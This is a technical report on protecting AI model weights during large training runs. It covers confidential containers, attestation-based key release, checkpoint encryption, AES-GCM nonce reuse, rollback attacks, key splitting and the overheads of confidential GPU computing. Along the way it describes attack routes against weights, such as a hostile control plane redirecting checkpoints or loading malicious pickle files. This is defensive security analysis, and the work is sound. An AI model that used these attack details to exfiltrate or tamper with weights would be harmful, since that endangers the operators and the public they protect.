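The model's decryption key has to pass through systems that the operator doesn't trust. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), shows how to protect it on the way. The virtual machine creates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation evidence. The key service encrypts the decryption key with that public key, and only the virtual machine has the private key needed to decrypt it. The prototype ran inference in a single cloud machine without Kubernetes, but the same exchange would work for a pod.

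Trustee can also release credentials, according to Red Hat (2026), so the S3 key no longer has to be in etcd. The operator must keep Trustee out of the cluster administrators' control. Otherwise, someone who took over an administrator's account could add malicious software to the approved list and then request the keys.

#### Checking the container image

The measurement in step 2 doesn't cover the training program, because the virtual machine downloads the program's image after it has booted. Asad and colleagues describe two ways to make the measurement cover it indirectly. The measured software can include a list of approved images, which is strict but needs a new measurement whenever the list changes. Or it can include a public key and accept any image signed with the matching private key. The software for a long pretraining run changes fairly rarely, so a list seems practical. An attacker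 who stole the private key could approve a malicious training program, and attestation would still succeed.

#### A boundary around the pod or the node

The operator can instead put the whole node in one confidential virtual machine. Asad and colleagues, who work for the company that develops C8s, find this attractive when a single organisation is doing the training, partly because pods on the node can share accelerators. But the pods also share a kernel, so a pod with a kernel exploit could read another pod's memory.

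For a large run, a boundary around the pod seems better than one around the node. Each training pod uses all the accelerators in its node, so there is no need to share them. The pod boundary also keeps the kubelet, containerd and the host's monitoring agents away from the weights, whereas the node boundary encloses them with the training program. Each extra virtual machine needs a few hundred megabytes of memory, which is negligible on a host with 1.6 TB.

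Engineers lose some of the tools they would use to debug a stalled run. A policy inside the virtual machine can block exec, and Red Hat (2025) notes that attempts to read a pod's logs are also untrusted. A company would have to build approved diagnostics into the measured software beforehand, because a general debugging login would let the attacker back in.

### What the control plane can still do

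The control plane can still stop the run by refusing to schedule pods, shutting down their virtual machines or cutting their network connections. NVIDIA says confidential computing doesn't guarantee availability. The control plane can also see when pods start, which nodes they use and how much data they send, which could reveal the size of the model and the checkpoint schedule.

Its power over settings is more dangerous for the weights. Edgeless Systems' *Security overview* lists environment variables, storage mounts and pod metadata among what an untrusted control plane can alter. In the Red Hat example, the pods get the S3 address and the key from the same secret. An attacker who changed both could make a correctly attested training program upload plaintext checkpoints to their own storage without breaking the hardware isolation.

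The control plane could also misroute traffic inside the job. PyTorch processes commonly find their coordinator through an address in an environment variable, and a false address could connect a pod to an attacker's machine. In C8s, a pod gets a certificate only after attestation and refuses connections from any peer without one, so a misrouted connection fails instead of leaking data.

Mounts can also let an attack into the virtual machine. If an attacker replaced the mounted storage with a malicious checkpoint in pickle format, loading the checkpoint could run the attacker's code inside the machine after attestation had succeeded.

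NVIDIA warns that ordinary environment variables can be manipulated unless Trustee supplies them as sealed secrets, which are encrypted settings that only an attested pod can open. A training run should get its storage address, its coordinator's address and the list of files to load from sealed secrets or the measured software.

### How far accelerator support has come

In 2026, Confidential Containers can protect a single training node, but its supported configurations don't extend to a training cluster. An early-access version from NVIDIA worked only with AMD processors and one accelerator per pod. The first general release came in May 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, it supports AMD and Intel processors and can give one pod all the accelerators in an H100, H200 or B200 server. The document describes the system as running inference and doesn't mention training. NVIDIA's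 draft *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 add the newer B300.

Red Hat has since moved its version from preview to full support on customers' own hardware. It covers several accelerators on a single Intel node. Support on Microsoft's Azure cloud is still in preview.

The main obstacle to larger jobs is the network between nodes. Training clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, a form of RDMA that bypasses the host's memory as well as its operating system. NVIDIA (2025) listed it as incompatible with confidential computing in the notes for an August 2025 driver. Without it, data has to pass through the virtual machine's memory, which is slower. In Llama 3's layout, each node gathers about 51 GB of weights in every step, nearly all of it from other nodes, so the slower route could slow the whole run. Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's online magazine, describes jobs across several nodes as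 one direction in which support for NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators is heading.

Some copies of the weights fit on a single server. A server with eight B200 accelerators has about 1.4 TB of accelerator memory, enough to evaluate an 810 GB export of Llama 3 in a single confidential pod. An operator could already use confidential pods to protect evaluation servers and any inference engines that fit on one node, while the main training job still runs on ordinary nodes.

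## Can checkpoints be encrypted before they reach storage?

A run can encrypt its checkpoints in the filesystem client, in the training process or in the accelerator. In each case, the storage servers and their drives, snapshots and backups hold only ciphertext. The choice determines how much of the node still handles plaintext and whether the run can detect tampering with a file.

| Where encryption happens | What can still read plaintext on the node | What detects an altered checkpoint |
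|---|---|---|
| Filesystem client | Accelerator, training process, kernel | Nothing |
| Training process | Accelerator, training process, kernel | A tag on each piece |
| Accelerator | Accelerator only | A tag on each piece |

### In the filesystem client

Lustre clients have been able to encrypt file contents since version 2.14, according to Whamcloud's *Lustre Client Encryption* (2024). They use the Linux library fscrypt. A user sets a master key for a directory. For each new file, the client picks a random 16-byte number, stores it with the file and combines it with the master key to derive a key for that file alone. It then encrypts each 4,096-byte block before sending it. Only the clients need the master key. Ceph, another distributed filesystem, has the same design, and its servers do not have the keys, according to its documentation.

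Client encryption needs no change to the training software, and it is fairly fast. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2022) reports tests on one client in which large writes were 30–35% slower in the first benchmarks and 5–10% slower after optimization. Reads were less than 10% slower. Kerberos encryption caused a much larger slowdown in Degremont and Dauchy's tests. Client encryption also hides file contents on the storage network, and the servers don't have to decrypt anything.

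Encrypting checkpoints before they reach storage does little to protect the node that writes them. The page cache always holds plaintext. According to Buisson's (2020) Lustre documentation, direct I/O on an encrypted file falls back to buffered writing, so a run would lose the easiest way to avoid a cached copy. Removing the key frees the memory that holds the cached plaintext but does not wipe it, and an attacker who can read kernel memory gets every key in use.

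The clients also can't tell whether someone has altered a file. Lustre's usual cipher mode, AES-XTS, produces ciphertext the same length as the plaintext, which leaves no room for a check value. Someone who controlled a storage server could change a block, and the client would decrypt it to different numbers without reporting an error. The attacker couldn't choose those numbers, but a few very wrong weights could ruin a training run.

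Fscrypt also complicates backups because it normally prevents administrators from copying the ciphertext without users' keys (Buisson, 2023, *Lustre Client Encryption*). Encrypting checkpoints in the training process avoids this problem because backup software can copy the encrypted files like any others.

### How AES-GCM works

AES is a cipher that uses a secret key to scramble 16 bytes at a time. AES-GCM is a common way to apply it to longer messages, and it also detects changes. Each block of ciphertext is

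Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, N, i).

Here Pᵢ is a 16-byte block of plaintext, K is the key, i is the block's number, and N is the nonce, a value the software uses only once with each key. ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The software then computes a 16-byte tag from the key, the nonce and all the ciphertext. The program reading the message recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags don't match. Without the key, an attacker has almost no chance of producing a valid tag for altered data.

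The usual format has 12 bytes for the nonce and 4 for the block number, which allows about 4.3 billion blocks. At 16 bytes per block, a message can be at most 64 GiB (about 69 GB) before the block numbers repeat. One process's share of a Llama 3 checkpoint is about 297 MB, well under that limit. But eight processes wrote Yao and He's 923 GB checkpoint, an average of 115 GB each, so files of that size would have to be split into several messages for encryption.

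Reusing a nonce with the same key is much more dangerous. If two checkpoints were encrypted with the same key and nonce, XORing their ciphertexts would cancel the encryption and leave the XOR of their plaintexts. A thief who already had the older weights could then compute the newer ones. Reuse can also reveal the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which would let an attacker forge tags.

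A crash can easily lead to nonce reuse if the software uses the step number as the nonce. Suppose a run saves at step 1,100, crashes, resumes from step 1,000 and reaches step 1,100 again with slightly different weights. It then encrypts the new weights with the same nonce as the old ones.

Random nonces avoid this, but NIST's rules allow only about 4.3 billion of them per key. If the Llama 3 run encrypted its checkpoints in 1 MB pieces, each save would use 4.86 million nonces, and the run would reach the limit after about 880 saves, or eight days at one save every 13.4 minutes. A new random key for each checkpoint solves both problems.

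### In the training process

PyTorch has an experimental hook for transforming checkpoint data, StreamTransformExtension, and encryption is one of its listed uses. But Meta's source code for it includes only compression, so a team has to write the encryption itself. The hook runs after the data has reached host memory, so the staging copy there is still in plaintext.

A team that added AES-GCM here could still leave several gaps. They are visible in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.checkpoint._backports.filesystem* (2025), a modified copy of PyTorch's reader and writer:

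- The metadata file doesn't go through the hook. It remains a plaintext pickle file, so an attacker who controls storage can read the name and shape of every tensor. A malicious replacement could run code inside the training process and probably get the key too.
- The same metadata determines whether the reader decrypts a tensor. An attacker who removed that entry could substitute unencrypted tensors, and the reader would load them without checking a tag.
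- If the team chooses the safetensors format, the writer puts the tensors directly into the file without using the hook. A team that combined the safer format with an encryption hook could end up storing plaintext.

The team can close these gaps by signing the metadata, storing it in a format that can't run code, and making the reader reject any unencrypted tensor. It also needs to inspect the stored files to check that they contain ciphertext, because they may not even when encryption is turned on.

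*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a file format that extends safetensors, avoids most of these mistakes. It encrypts each tensor with its own random key, then encrypts (wraps) that key with a master key. The header holds the wrapped keys, nonces and tags, which add about 0.25 KB per tensor. The header is readable, so existing software can find tensors in the file, and a digital signature protects it from changes.

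The format is meant for distributing finished models, so it would suit the exports that a run sends to evaluation servers. A full training checkpoint has thousands of files, and valid signatures on each file don't prove the files belong to the same save. A team would also need a signed list of all the files in each checkpoint.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that users could save time by encrypting only the most sensitive tensors. This is a poor tradeoff for a large run, because encrypting everything adds little time and a government that stole most of a model might be able to retrain the missing parts.

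### What does the encryption cost?

One core of a recent Intel server processor can encrypt about 13.9 GB per second with AES-256-GCM, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The cost for a Llama 3 checkpoint is then

4,860 GB ÷ 13.9 GB/s ≈ 350 core-seconds.

Split across 2,048 nodes, encryption would take 0.17 seconds per save on one core of each node. At 107 saves a day, the cluster would use about ten core-hours a day for encryption. In Yao and He's job, one node had to save 923 GB, which would take 66 seconds to encrypt on one core or about 8 seconds on eight. The save took about 70 seconds.

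Measured overhead can be much higher. On average, CryptoTensors took about 62% longer than safetensors to save a model from PyTorch, and it took nearly twice as long for the largest model tested. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the delay to memory copying. Saving one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.40 seconds without encryption and 0.61 seconds with it. The library duplicates each tensor before encrypting it, and this copying accounted for 78% of the difference. Encryption accounted for the other 22%. Without the copy, encryption would have slowed that save by about 11%.

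That tensor is roughly the size of one Llama 3 process's share, so even the slow version would add only about 0.2 seconds to a save if every process handled its own share. The extra memory may matter more, since the library's peak memory use rose by about half when it wrote a file.

An encrypted model with 32 billion weights took 95 seconds to load in PyTorch, compared with 1.6 seconds for the unencrypted one. This gap exaggerates how much encryption slows loading, because the unencrypted file must already have been in memory. It loaded at about 40 GB per second, far faster than the test machine's hard disk can read. When Zhu and colleagues profiled the loading of one tensor, decryption took less than 14% of the time, and most of the rest was spent copying data and passing it to Python.

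A team could use some of this spare speed to reduce how long the plaintext staging copy exists. PyTorch accepts custom staging code, which could encrypt each tensor soon after it reaches host memory. With one core per process, this would add about 0.02 seconds to Llama 3's pause. The difficult part would be keeping the information PyTorch needs to reshard the checkpoint.

#### Compression has to come first

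Good ciphertext looks random, so a storage system that compresses files automatically would save almost no space on encrypted checkpoints.

In a test with IBM, PyTorch's developers used the same hook to compress checkpoints by 22%. Saving took 8–10% longer with eight threads per process and 57–65% longer with one, so compression may well slow saving more than encryption does. These checkpoints took up about two bytes per weight, which suggests they contained no optimizer state. Full checkpoints would probably shrink less, as they did in NVIDIA's tests.

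The hook accepts several transforms, but the loading code in NVIDIA's copy appears to undo them in the wrong order. A single transform that compresses and then encrypts would be safer.

### In the accelerator

An accelerator can encrypt a checkpoint before sending it to the host, so the host receives and stores only ciphertext. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues built this into an experimental accelerator from the chip company Graphcore and described it in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022). The accelerator's encryption engines sit between the processor cores and the host link, take up less than 1% of the chip and run at the link's full speed.

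A security chip on the same board manages the keys. When a job starts, the owners of the model and the training data check an attestation report, and each sends the chip a secret random number. The chip combines these numbers to derive the checkpoint key. To resume after a failure, each owner sends the old number and a new one. The chip can then recompute the old key to read the last checkpoint and derive a new key for later ones. The new key prevents the nonce reuse that a crash could otherwise cause.

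The accelerator encrypts data in frames of up to 1 KB. Each frame has a 16-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, which together take up about 3% of the space. The nonce encodes the number of times the job has resumed, the checkpoint's number, the chip, the core and the frame's position. When a core reads a frame back, it checks that the frame has the expected nonce, so the host can't swap two frames or mix frames from different checkpoints.

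The evidence for this design is still limited. Vaswani and colleagues tested one chip on small image-recognition models. Training slowed by 3% for the largest model and 58% for the smallest, mostly because of setup time, which would be a negligible share of a longer job. They had not implemented secure resumption, so they did not test resuming training from a checkpoint. The prototype also did not encrypt the links between chips.

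In confidential mode, NVIDIA's accelerators encrypt the data they send to the host, but Asad and Grunseid confirmed that software on the host decrypts it. The training process would therefore have to encrypt the checkpoint again before writing it to storage. A program on the accelerator could encrypt the checkpoint before sending it to the host, but on an ordinary node the host controls which programs the accelerator runs and could probably obtain the key.

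### Can an attacker return an old checkpoint?

A valid tag proves that someone with the key wrote the data, but not when. In a rollback attack, someone who controls storage could hide the newest checkpoint and return one from last week, and every tag would still match.

A rollback could make the run repeat a week of training after every failure, or bring back damage that engineers had already removed, though it doesn't reveal the weights. If the software derives nonces from the step number and keeps the same key, the repeated training would also reuse nonces, so an attacker could use a rollback to weaken the encryption.

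The run needs a record, kept outside the storage system, that an attacker can't roll back to an earlier version. After each save, the coordinator could send the checkpoint's number and a hash of its signed file list to a trusted counter that accepts only increasing numbers. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data does. On resuming, the software would reject any checkpoint that didn't match the latest record. The record would take up only about 40 bytes and change every few minutes.

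The run must finish writing a checkpoint before it advances the counter, and keep the previous checkpoint until the counter has changed. Otherwise, a crash during the write could leave the counter pointing to a checkpoint that doesn't exist.

An ordinary virtual machine is a poor place for this counter because its administrator could reset the counter by restoring an old snapshot of the machine. A security chip would be better, as would several separately managed machines that have to agree. Engineers sometimes have good reason to return to an older checkpoint, so people must also be able to approve exceptions. Vaswani and colleagues left rollback protection out of their design, but their attestation report includes the number of the checkpoint the job is about to load. The owners could refuse an old checkpoint if they kept their own record of the latest number.

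### Reading only part of a checkpoint

Software should check a message's tag before using any of its contents, so it can't safely read less than a whole message. CryptoTensors treats each tensor as one message and decrypts all of it even when a program requests only a slice.

When resharding, a process often needs only part of each saved piece. If each piece is encrypted as a single message, a process that needs 2,000 rows from each of two 3,000-row pieces would have to decrypt all 6,000 rows to get 4,000. PyTorch's standard reader loads both pieces whole even without encryption, so it would read no extra data. Software that reads more selectively could encrypt in 1 MB messages. Their nonces and tags would add only about 136 MB to a 4.86 TB checkpoint.

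Each of Graphcore's much smaller frames carries the chip and core numbers of the core it is meant for, so resuming on a different number of chips would need another way to assign frames to cores.

The harder problem is deciding which keys each process receives. If one key decrypts the entire checkpoint, every node that loads part of it also holds the key to the rest. A node in Llama 3's layout normally handles a sixteenth of the model, but an attacker on that node could use its key and storage access to decrypt the whole checkpoint.

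A separate key for each layer would limit this, because a node in that layout would need only about eight of the 126 keys. CryptoTensors already has a key for every tensor, but it gives the loading program the master key that unwraps them all. For a training run, the key service should keep the master key and unwrap only the keys each node needs.

### Who holds the keys?

Encryption protects the checkpoints only from people and programs that can't get the key. A University of Tübingen cluster guide includes a Slurm script that reads a password from a file, unlocks an encrypted Lustre folder, runs the job and locks the folder again. Root on the node can read the password file. If the file is on a shared filesystem that accepts the user IDs clients send without checking them, root on another node can probably read it too.

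IBM warns that encryption in its GPFS filesystem can't protect data from a malicious cluster administrator. The key service, like Trustee, therefore has to be outside the control of both cluster and storage administrators.

A training process can encrypt a checkpoint without getting a secret key from the service. It can make a random key, encrypt its tensors with it, encrypt that key with the service's public key and then erase its unencrypted copy of the key. Someone who broke into the node later couldn't open earlier checkpoints without asking the service. A state could store stolen ciphertext for decades, so the public-key method should be designed to resist quantum computers.

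Wrapping data keys also makes the master key easy to replace. AWS's key service, for example, can re-encrypt a wrapped data key under a new master key without revealing the data key to the client, so terabytes of checkpoints don't have to be rewritten. But a thief who has already unwrapped the old data keys can still use them to decrypt those checkpoints.

#### Releasing keys after a failure

If a run fails several times a day, waiting for a person to approve every restart would waste too much time. An automatic service could instead release keys for the newest checkpoint to nodes that pass attestation, while requests for older checkpoints or exports would need human approval. If the run could recover from all but one failure a month using replicas or copies in memory, people could approve every use of a stored checkpoint.

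#### Splitting a key among several people

Shamir's secret sharing (1979) splits a key so that no single person can use it. If two people are required, the key is the value at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one point on that line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Requiring three people takes a parabola, four a cubic, and so on. Real systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.

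The table assumes five people, each with a 5% chance of losing their share and a 5% chance of having it stolen, all independently.

| Shares needed | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 3 million | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 1 in 3 million |

Graphcore's design is like the last row, because every owner must supply a number to recompute the key. That suits companies that don't trust one another, but an operator with one very expensive run would probably prefer to let any three of five keyholders recover the key. The risks to keyholders wouldn't be independent, since a state that targeted one would probably target them all. The shares should also be combined only inside protected hardware, because whatever combines them has the complete key.

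#### Losing a key

If the operator loses a key, every checkpoint that depends on it becomes unreadable. A healthy run can recover, because the accelerators still hold the current state and can save it again under a new key. The run is lost only if a failure destroys that state first. Operators should test each new master key by restoring a checkpoint with it before they delete the checkpoints that use the old key.

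### Deleting checkpoints by deleting keys

Encryption also lets an operator destroy old checkpoints without finding every copy of them. Once all copies of the key are gone, the ciphertext left in snapshots, backups and discarded drives is unreadable. If each checkpoint has its own key, the operator can destroy one checkpoint without affecting the others. Separate 32-byte keys for the run's 5,800 possible checkpoints would take up only about 186 KB.

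If each checkpoint's wrapped key is stored in a file beside it, a snapshot preserves both. Anyone who can use the master key can then still decrypt the snapshot's copy of the checkpoint, even after the operator deletes the wrapped key from the live directory. To prevent this, the operator has to delete the master key, which also makes every other checkpoint under it unreadable.

Checkpoints that expire together should therefore share a master key. One key could cover a day's hourly checkpoints, and the operator would delete it when the last of them expired. Checkpoints meant to last for months would need a different key. The key service's backups have to expire on the same schedule, or an administrator could restore a deleted key along with the checkpoints it opens.

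## Can the weights be hidden from the host while training runs?

Encrypting checkpoints doesn't protect the weights on the machine that writes them, because root on that machine can read them from the training process. Confidential computing can prevent this on a single server, and on recent hardware it slows training by about 10–13%. Protecting a run across many servers is much harder, because enabling confidential computing has so far blocked the fast network path between accelerators in different servers.

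### How a confidential server starts

The training program runs inside a confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how NVIDIA's two previous generations of accelerators join one:

1. The accelerator restarts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The processor creates the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never receive. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
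3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the accelerator's firmware agree on a session key by Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each side sends a public value and combines the one it receives with a private value. Both get the same key, but someone who recorded the exchange can't compute it.
4. The virtual machine checks a signed attestation report from the accelerator. Programs can use the accelerator only after this check succeeds.
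5. When the job ends, the system clears the accelerator's state and destroys the session keys.

The fourth step also protects the third, because without it an impostor could carry out one exchange with the driver and another with the accelerator, then read everything they sent each other. The accelerator proves its identity with a key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip, and the processor issues a separate report for the virtual machine. A key service can check both the proof and the report before it releases the key to a checkpoint, as in Confidential Containers.

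The accelerator can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts data with AES-GCM and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of memory the host can also read. The accelerator fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it internally. Each end keeps its own count of messages and uses it as the nonce. If the host replays an old message, the receiver's count no longer matches the one used to encrypt that message, and the tag check fails.

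### What stays readable, and to whom

The table shows where an eight-accelerator server holds or sends weights while training.

| Place | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory chips | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Link between host and accelerator | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Links between accelerators | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
| Accelerator memory | Plaintext inside the package | Plaintext inside the package |

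The package is the sealed module that contains the accelerator chip and its memory. Asad and Grunseid describe this memory as encrypted too, but they measured speed and did not audit security. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, trust the memory because outsiders can't easily tamper with it. Their account fits NVIDIA's design better, since the encryption engines work on data entering and leaving the accelerator.

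Software inside the virtual machine also gets plaintext, because the processor decrypts memory whenever that software reads it. Keeping the weights secret therefore still depends on the guest operating system (the one inside the virtual machine), the accelerator driver, PyTorch and every library the training program loads. It also depends on the processor's and accelerator's firmware, and on the companies that sign it. Outsiders can check only part of this. NVIDIA's design contains proprietary components and undocumented functions, which is why Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

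The host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators lose access to the weights. So does the baseboard management controller, which gets only basic health information from an accelerator in confidential mode. If an attacker used the controller to restart the node with altered software, the node would fail attestation and receive no checkpoint key.

An operator could easily undo this by installing the wrong software in the virtual machine. Slurm's slurmd runs as root, so inside the virtual machine it would have the same access to the weights as on an ordinary node. It should run outside, where it can start and stop the virtual machine but can't read its memory. Monitoring agents and remote login tools should also run outside.

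NVIDIA also offers a version without a hypervisor, called Confidential Bare Metal. It launched on 21 October 2026 for AI developers that rent whole servers, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer manages the server's software, and NVIDIA says the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This helps against a dishonest or compromised cloud company, but probably less against an intruder in the developer's own systems, because the operating system the developer installs would be inside the boundary.

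### What it costs in training

Asad and Grunseid ran paired tests on one server with eight B200 accelerators and Intel processors. In each pair, they changed only whether confidential computing was on.

| Training job | Step without it | Step with it | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
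| The same dense model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

A 13% slowdown would stretch a 54-day run to 61 days. The extra week would be expensive, but a company that expected a state to steal its model might accept it. The 8-bit result matters less than it seems, because 8-bit arithmetic was slower than 16-bit on this server even without confidential computing.

The arithmetic inside each accelerator ran at normal speed. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole loss to encrypted traffic between accelerators. In separate tests on four accelerators, encryption slowed direct copies by 11–18%. It also slowed all-reduce, the operation that sums gradients across accelerators, by 16%, from 185 to 156 GB per second.

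Lower bandwidth can't explain all of the 8-bit result. Even if a step consisted only of communication, an 18% loss of bandwidth would lengthen it by 22%, less than the measured 24%. Delays on small messages probably contributed, since a short write to another accelerator took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Slower commands may also have contributed. Each command from the host to an accelerator took about 12 microseconds longer, and the delay was greater when all eight accelerators shared a virtual machine.

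If commands are part of the problem, better software could recover some of the loss. A CUDA graph records a long series of commands so that the host can submit them all at once. In a synthetic test of text generation, it cut the time for a confidential step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal time. The paper has no such comparison for training.

Hiding the weights from the host slows inference much less than training. Asad and Grunseid measured overheads of 1–3% with well-configured software, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims 98% of normal performance. Neither figure applies to training, but at these overheads, protecting evaluation servers and the inference engines used in reinforcement learning would slow them only slightly.

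#### Earlier estimates were far worse

In January 2025, Lee and colleagues estimated that confidential computing would make data-parallel training on four accelerators 8.68 times slower on average. For GPT-2-XL, a small language model by current standards, each step took 41.6 times as long.

They traced the cost to the number of separate encrypted messages. In a ring all-reduce, each of n accelerators passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbour, in n − 1 rounds to add them up and n − 1 more to distribute the totals. Every round requires one encryption and one decryption on each accelerator. If a step contains k all-reduces, each accelerator performs

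4k(n − 1)

cryptographic operations. GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, so four accelerators each performed 1,704 operations. Combining gradients into larger messages cut the slowdown to about 3 times.

These figures come from encryption programs that Lee and colleagues wrote and ran on the accelerators, not from a real confidential system with several accelerators, because NVIDIA had not released a driver that supported one. GPT-2-XL also processed only one text at a time on each accelerator, which left little computation to hide the delays. The Blackwell results are a much better guide for a current run, though the advice to send fewer, larger messages may still be useful.

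### What happens to checkpoints

A checkpoint has to pass through the encrypted link to reach host memory. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second per accelerator on that link. Adding processor threads didn't help, because the driver encrypts each accelerator's traffic on a single core. With 16 threads, transfers to the accelerator slowed to 5.4 GB per second.

Another comparison in the same paper gives 3.5 GB per second with confidential computing and 51.6 without it. The table includes both confidential speeds and assumes 12 bytes per weight.

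| Run | Shard per accelerator | Copy at 10 GB/s | Copy at 3.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion weights, 16,384 accelerators | 297 MB | 0.03 s | 0.08 s |
| 41 billion weights, 8 accelerators | 61.5 GB | 6 s | 18 s |

The difference would barely affect the large run, because it divides the checkpoint among so many links. The small run pauses longer but fails much less often. Even at Solar Open's high failure rate, a single server would fail about once every 140 days. With a 6-second pause, the Young–Daly formula gives a save interval of 3.4 hours and a total time loss of about 0.1%.

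The pause to save a checkpoint may be harder to avoid than on an ordinary server. PyTorch's faster methods copy the weights into pinned memory while the next training step runs, but the tested virtual machines didn't support pinned buffers, and copies that normally run in the background made the program wait. Asad and Grunseid solved a similar problem in inference by moving the copy to a separate worker thread, and checkpoint software might be able to do the same.

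Jobs that keep their optimizer state in host memory have a bigger problem, because they use this link during every step. Yao and He's reinforcement learning job had about 115 GB of saved state per accelerator. Moving that state in and out once per step would take about 23 seconds at 10 GB per second, which would add less than 2% to their average step of 22 minutes. A pretraining job with six-second steps couldn't add a 23-second transfer to each one.

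The link's encryption ends inside the virtual machine, so the training process must still encrypt the checkpoint before writing it to storage. One core can encrypt a 61.5 GB shard in about 4.4 seconds, and this can happen in the background.

If the session key for the link never changed, an attacker who recorded the link for weeks and then obtained the key could decrypt everything, including each checkpoint that had crossed it. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's software can replace the key automatically, but according to NVIDIA's notes for an August 2025 driver, this didn't yet work for a single Blackwell accelerator. Even with one key, a run is very unlikely to exhaust the nonces, since there are about 8 × 10²⁸ of them.

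### Why large runs are harder

The system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 still blocked GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between network cards and accelerator memory, whenever confidential computing was on. Data for another node had to go from the accelerator to its virtual machine, across the network to the other node's virtual machine, and then to the destination accelerator. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training over this route.

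In Llama 3's layout, each accelerator receives about 6.3 GB of 16-bit weights from other nodes in each step and sends about as much. Exchanging 16-bit gradients would double the traffic, for a total of about 25 GB, which would take about 2.5 seconds on a link that handles 10 GB per second. A step in the Apertus tests took about 6 seconds, so a delay that long could slow a run substantially unless the software transferred most of the data during computation. The virtual machines would also have to encrypt the data again before sending it over the network.

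#### What TDISP changes

TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, is a standard that lets a virtual machine accept a device into its trusted boundary. The device can then read and write the machine's private memory directly, while the hardware encrypts the link between them. This removes the need for a bounce buffer and for the single core that fills it. According to Superuser, overhead should also be lower than with bounce buffers.

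The processor and the accelerator must both support TDISP, and any switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur said Blackwell accelerators can use TDISP with a compatible processor, but described this as a future option. It was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026.

For traffic between nodes, the network card also needs to support TDISP. It could then transfer data directly to and from accelerator memory inside the trusted boundary. But the card's firmware would become part of the trusted code base, because a flaw in it might expose the weights. The operator would give up some security for speed, though this would still be far safer than trusting the whole host.

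#### What Rubin changes

NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, extends the protection from a server to a rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 accelerators, 36 processors and the links between them. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production.

A rack of 72 accelerators could hold a complete replica of a very large model. Llama 3's 7.3 TB training state would take up about 101 GB on each accelerator, before counting activations, and a B200 already has 183 GB of usable memory. The traffic inside each layer could then stay on the rack's encrypted links, and a run on a single rack wouldn't need the slower route between nodes.

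A run across many racks still has to exchange gradients between them. For a model with 405 billion weights, each rack would have to send and receive roughly 810 GB of 16-bit gradients per step. The gradients need protection too, because a thief could use them to keep an old stolen checkpoint up to date. It is unclear from NVIDIA's announcement of a rack-wide domain whether network cards can transfer this data directly in confidential mode. Planning a confidential run across many racks would be risky until an operator has tested that.

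Rack-scale protection would also put all the weights in one rack, whereas Llama 3's layout spreads each copy across sixteen nodes. A flaw that breached the rack's shared boundary could expose the whole model.

Operators with other chips may not have these options. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal blog post by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and that AI companies use several kinds of chip. If a company trained a model on protected accelerators and then evaluated it on unprotected ones, a thief would target the evaluation copy.

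### Debugging a run that nobody can look into

Google DeepMind has said that enclaves, as these isolated environments are often called, make training harder to debug. NVIDIA's confidential mode, for example, turns off the accelerator's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler could no longer trace work on the accelerator and that the usual timing functions sometimes returned negative durations.

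This is a serious drawback for a run that may fail several times a day. Engineers would struggle to find out why one accelerator in thousands was slow, and they couldn't attach a debugger from the host. They could still time each step, profile the software in the virtual machine and record descriptions of the exchanges between accelerators, as Meta did for Llama 3. These methods would probably be enough to diagnose most hangs and slowdowns, but a rare numerical error could take much longer to trace.

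NVIDIA provides a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. An operator could use it on a small test cluster with a model of no value. The key service should not release real checkpoint keys to any machine in that mode, because an attacker could otherwise switch a node to that mode and request the keys.

### Attackers with physical access

NVIDIA's threat model covers software attacks and what it calls basic physical attacks. One stated goal is to prevent an interposer, a device inserted between two components to record the signals between them, from revealing data from host memory or from the link to the accelerator. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

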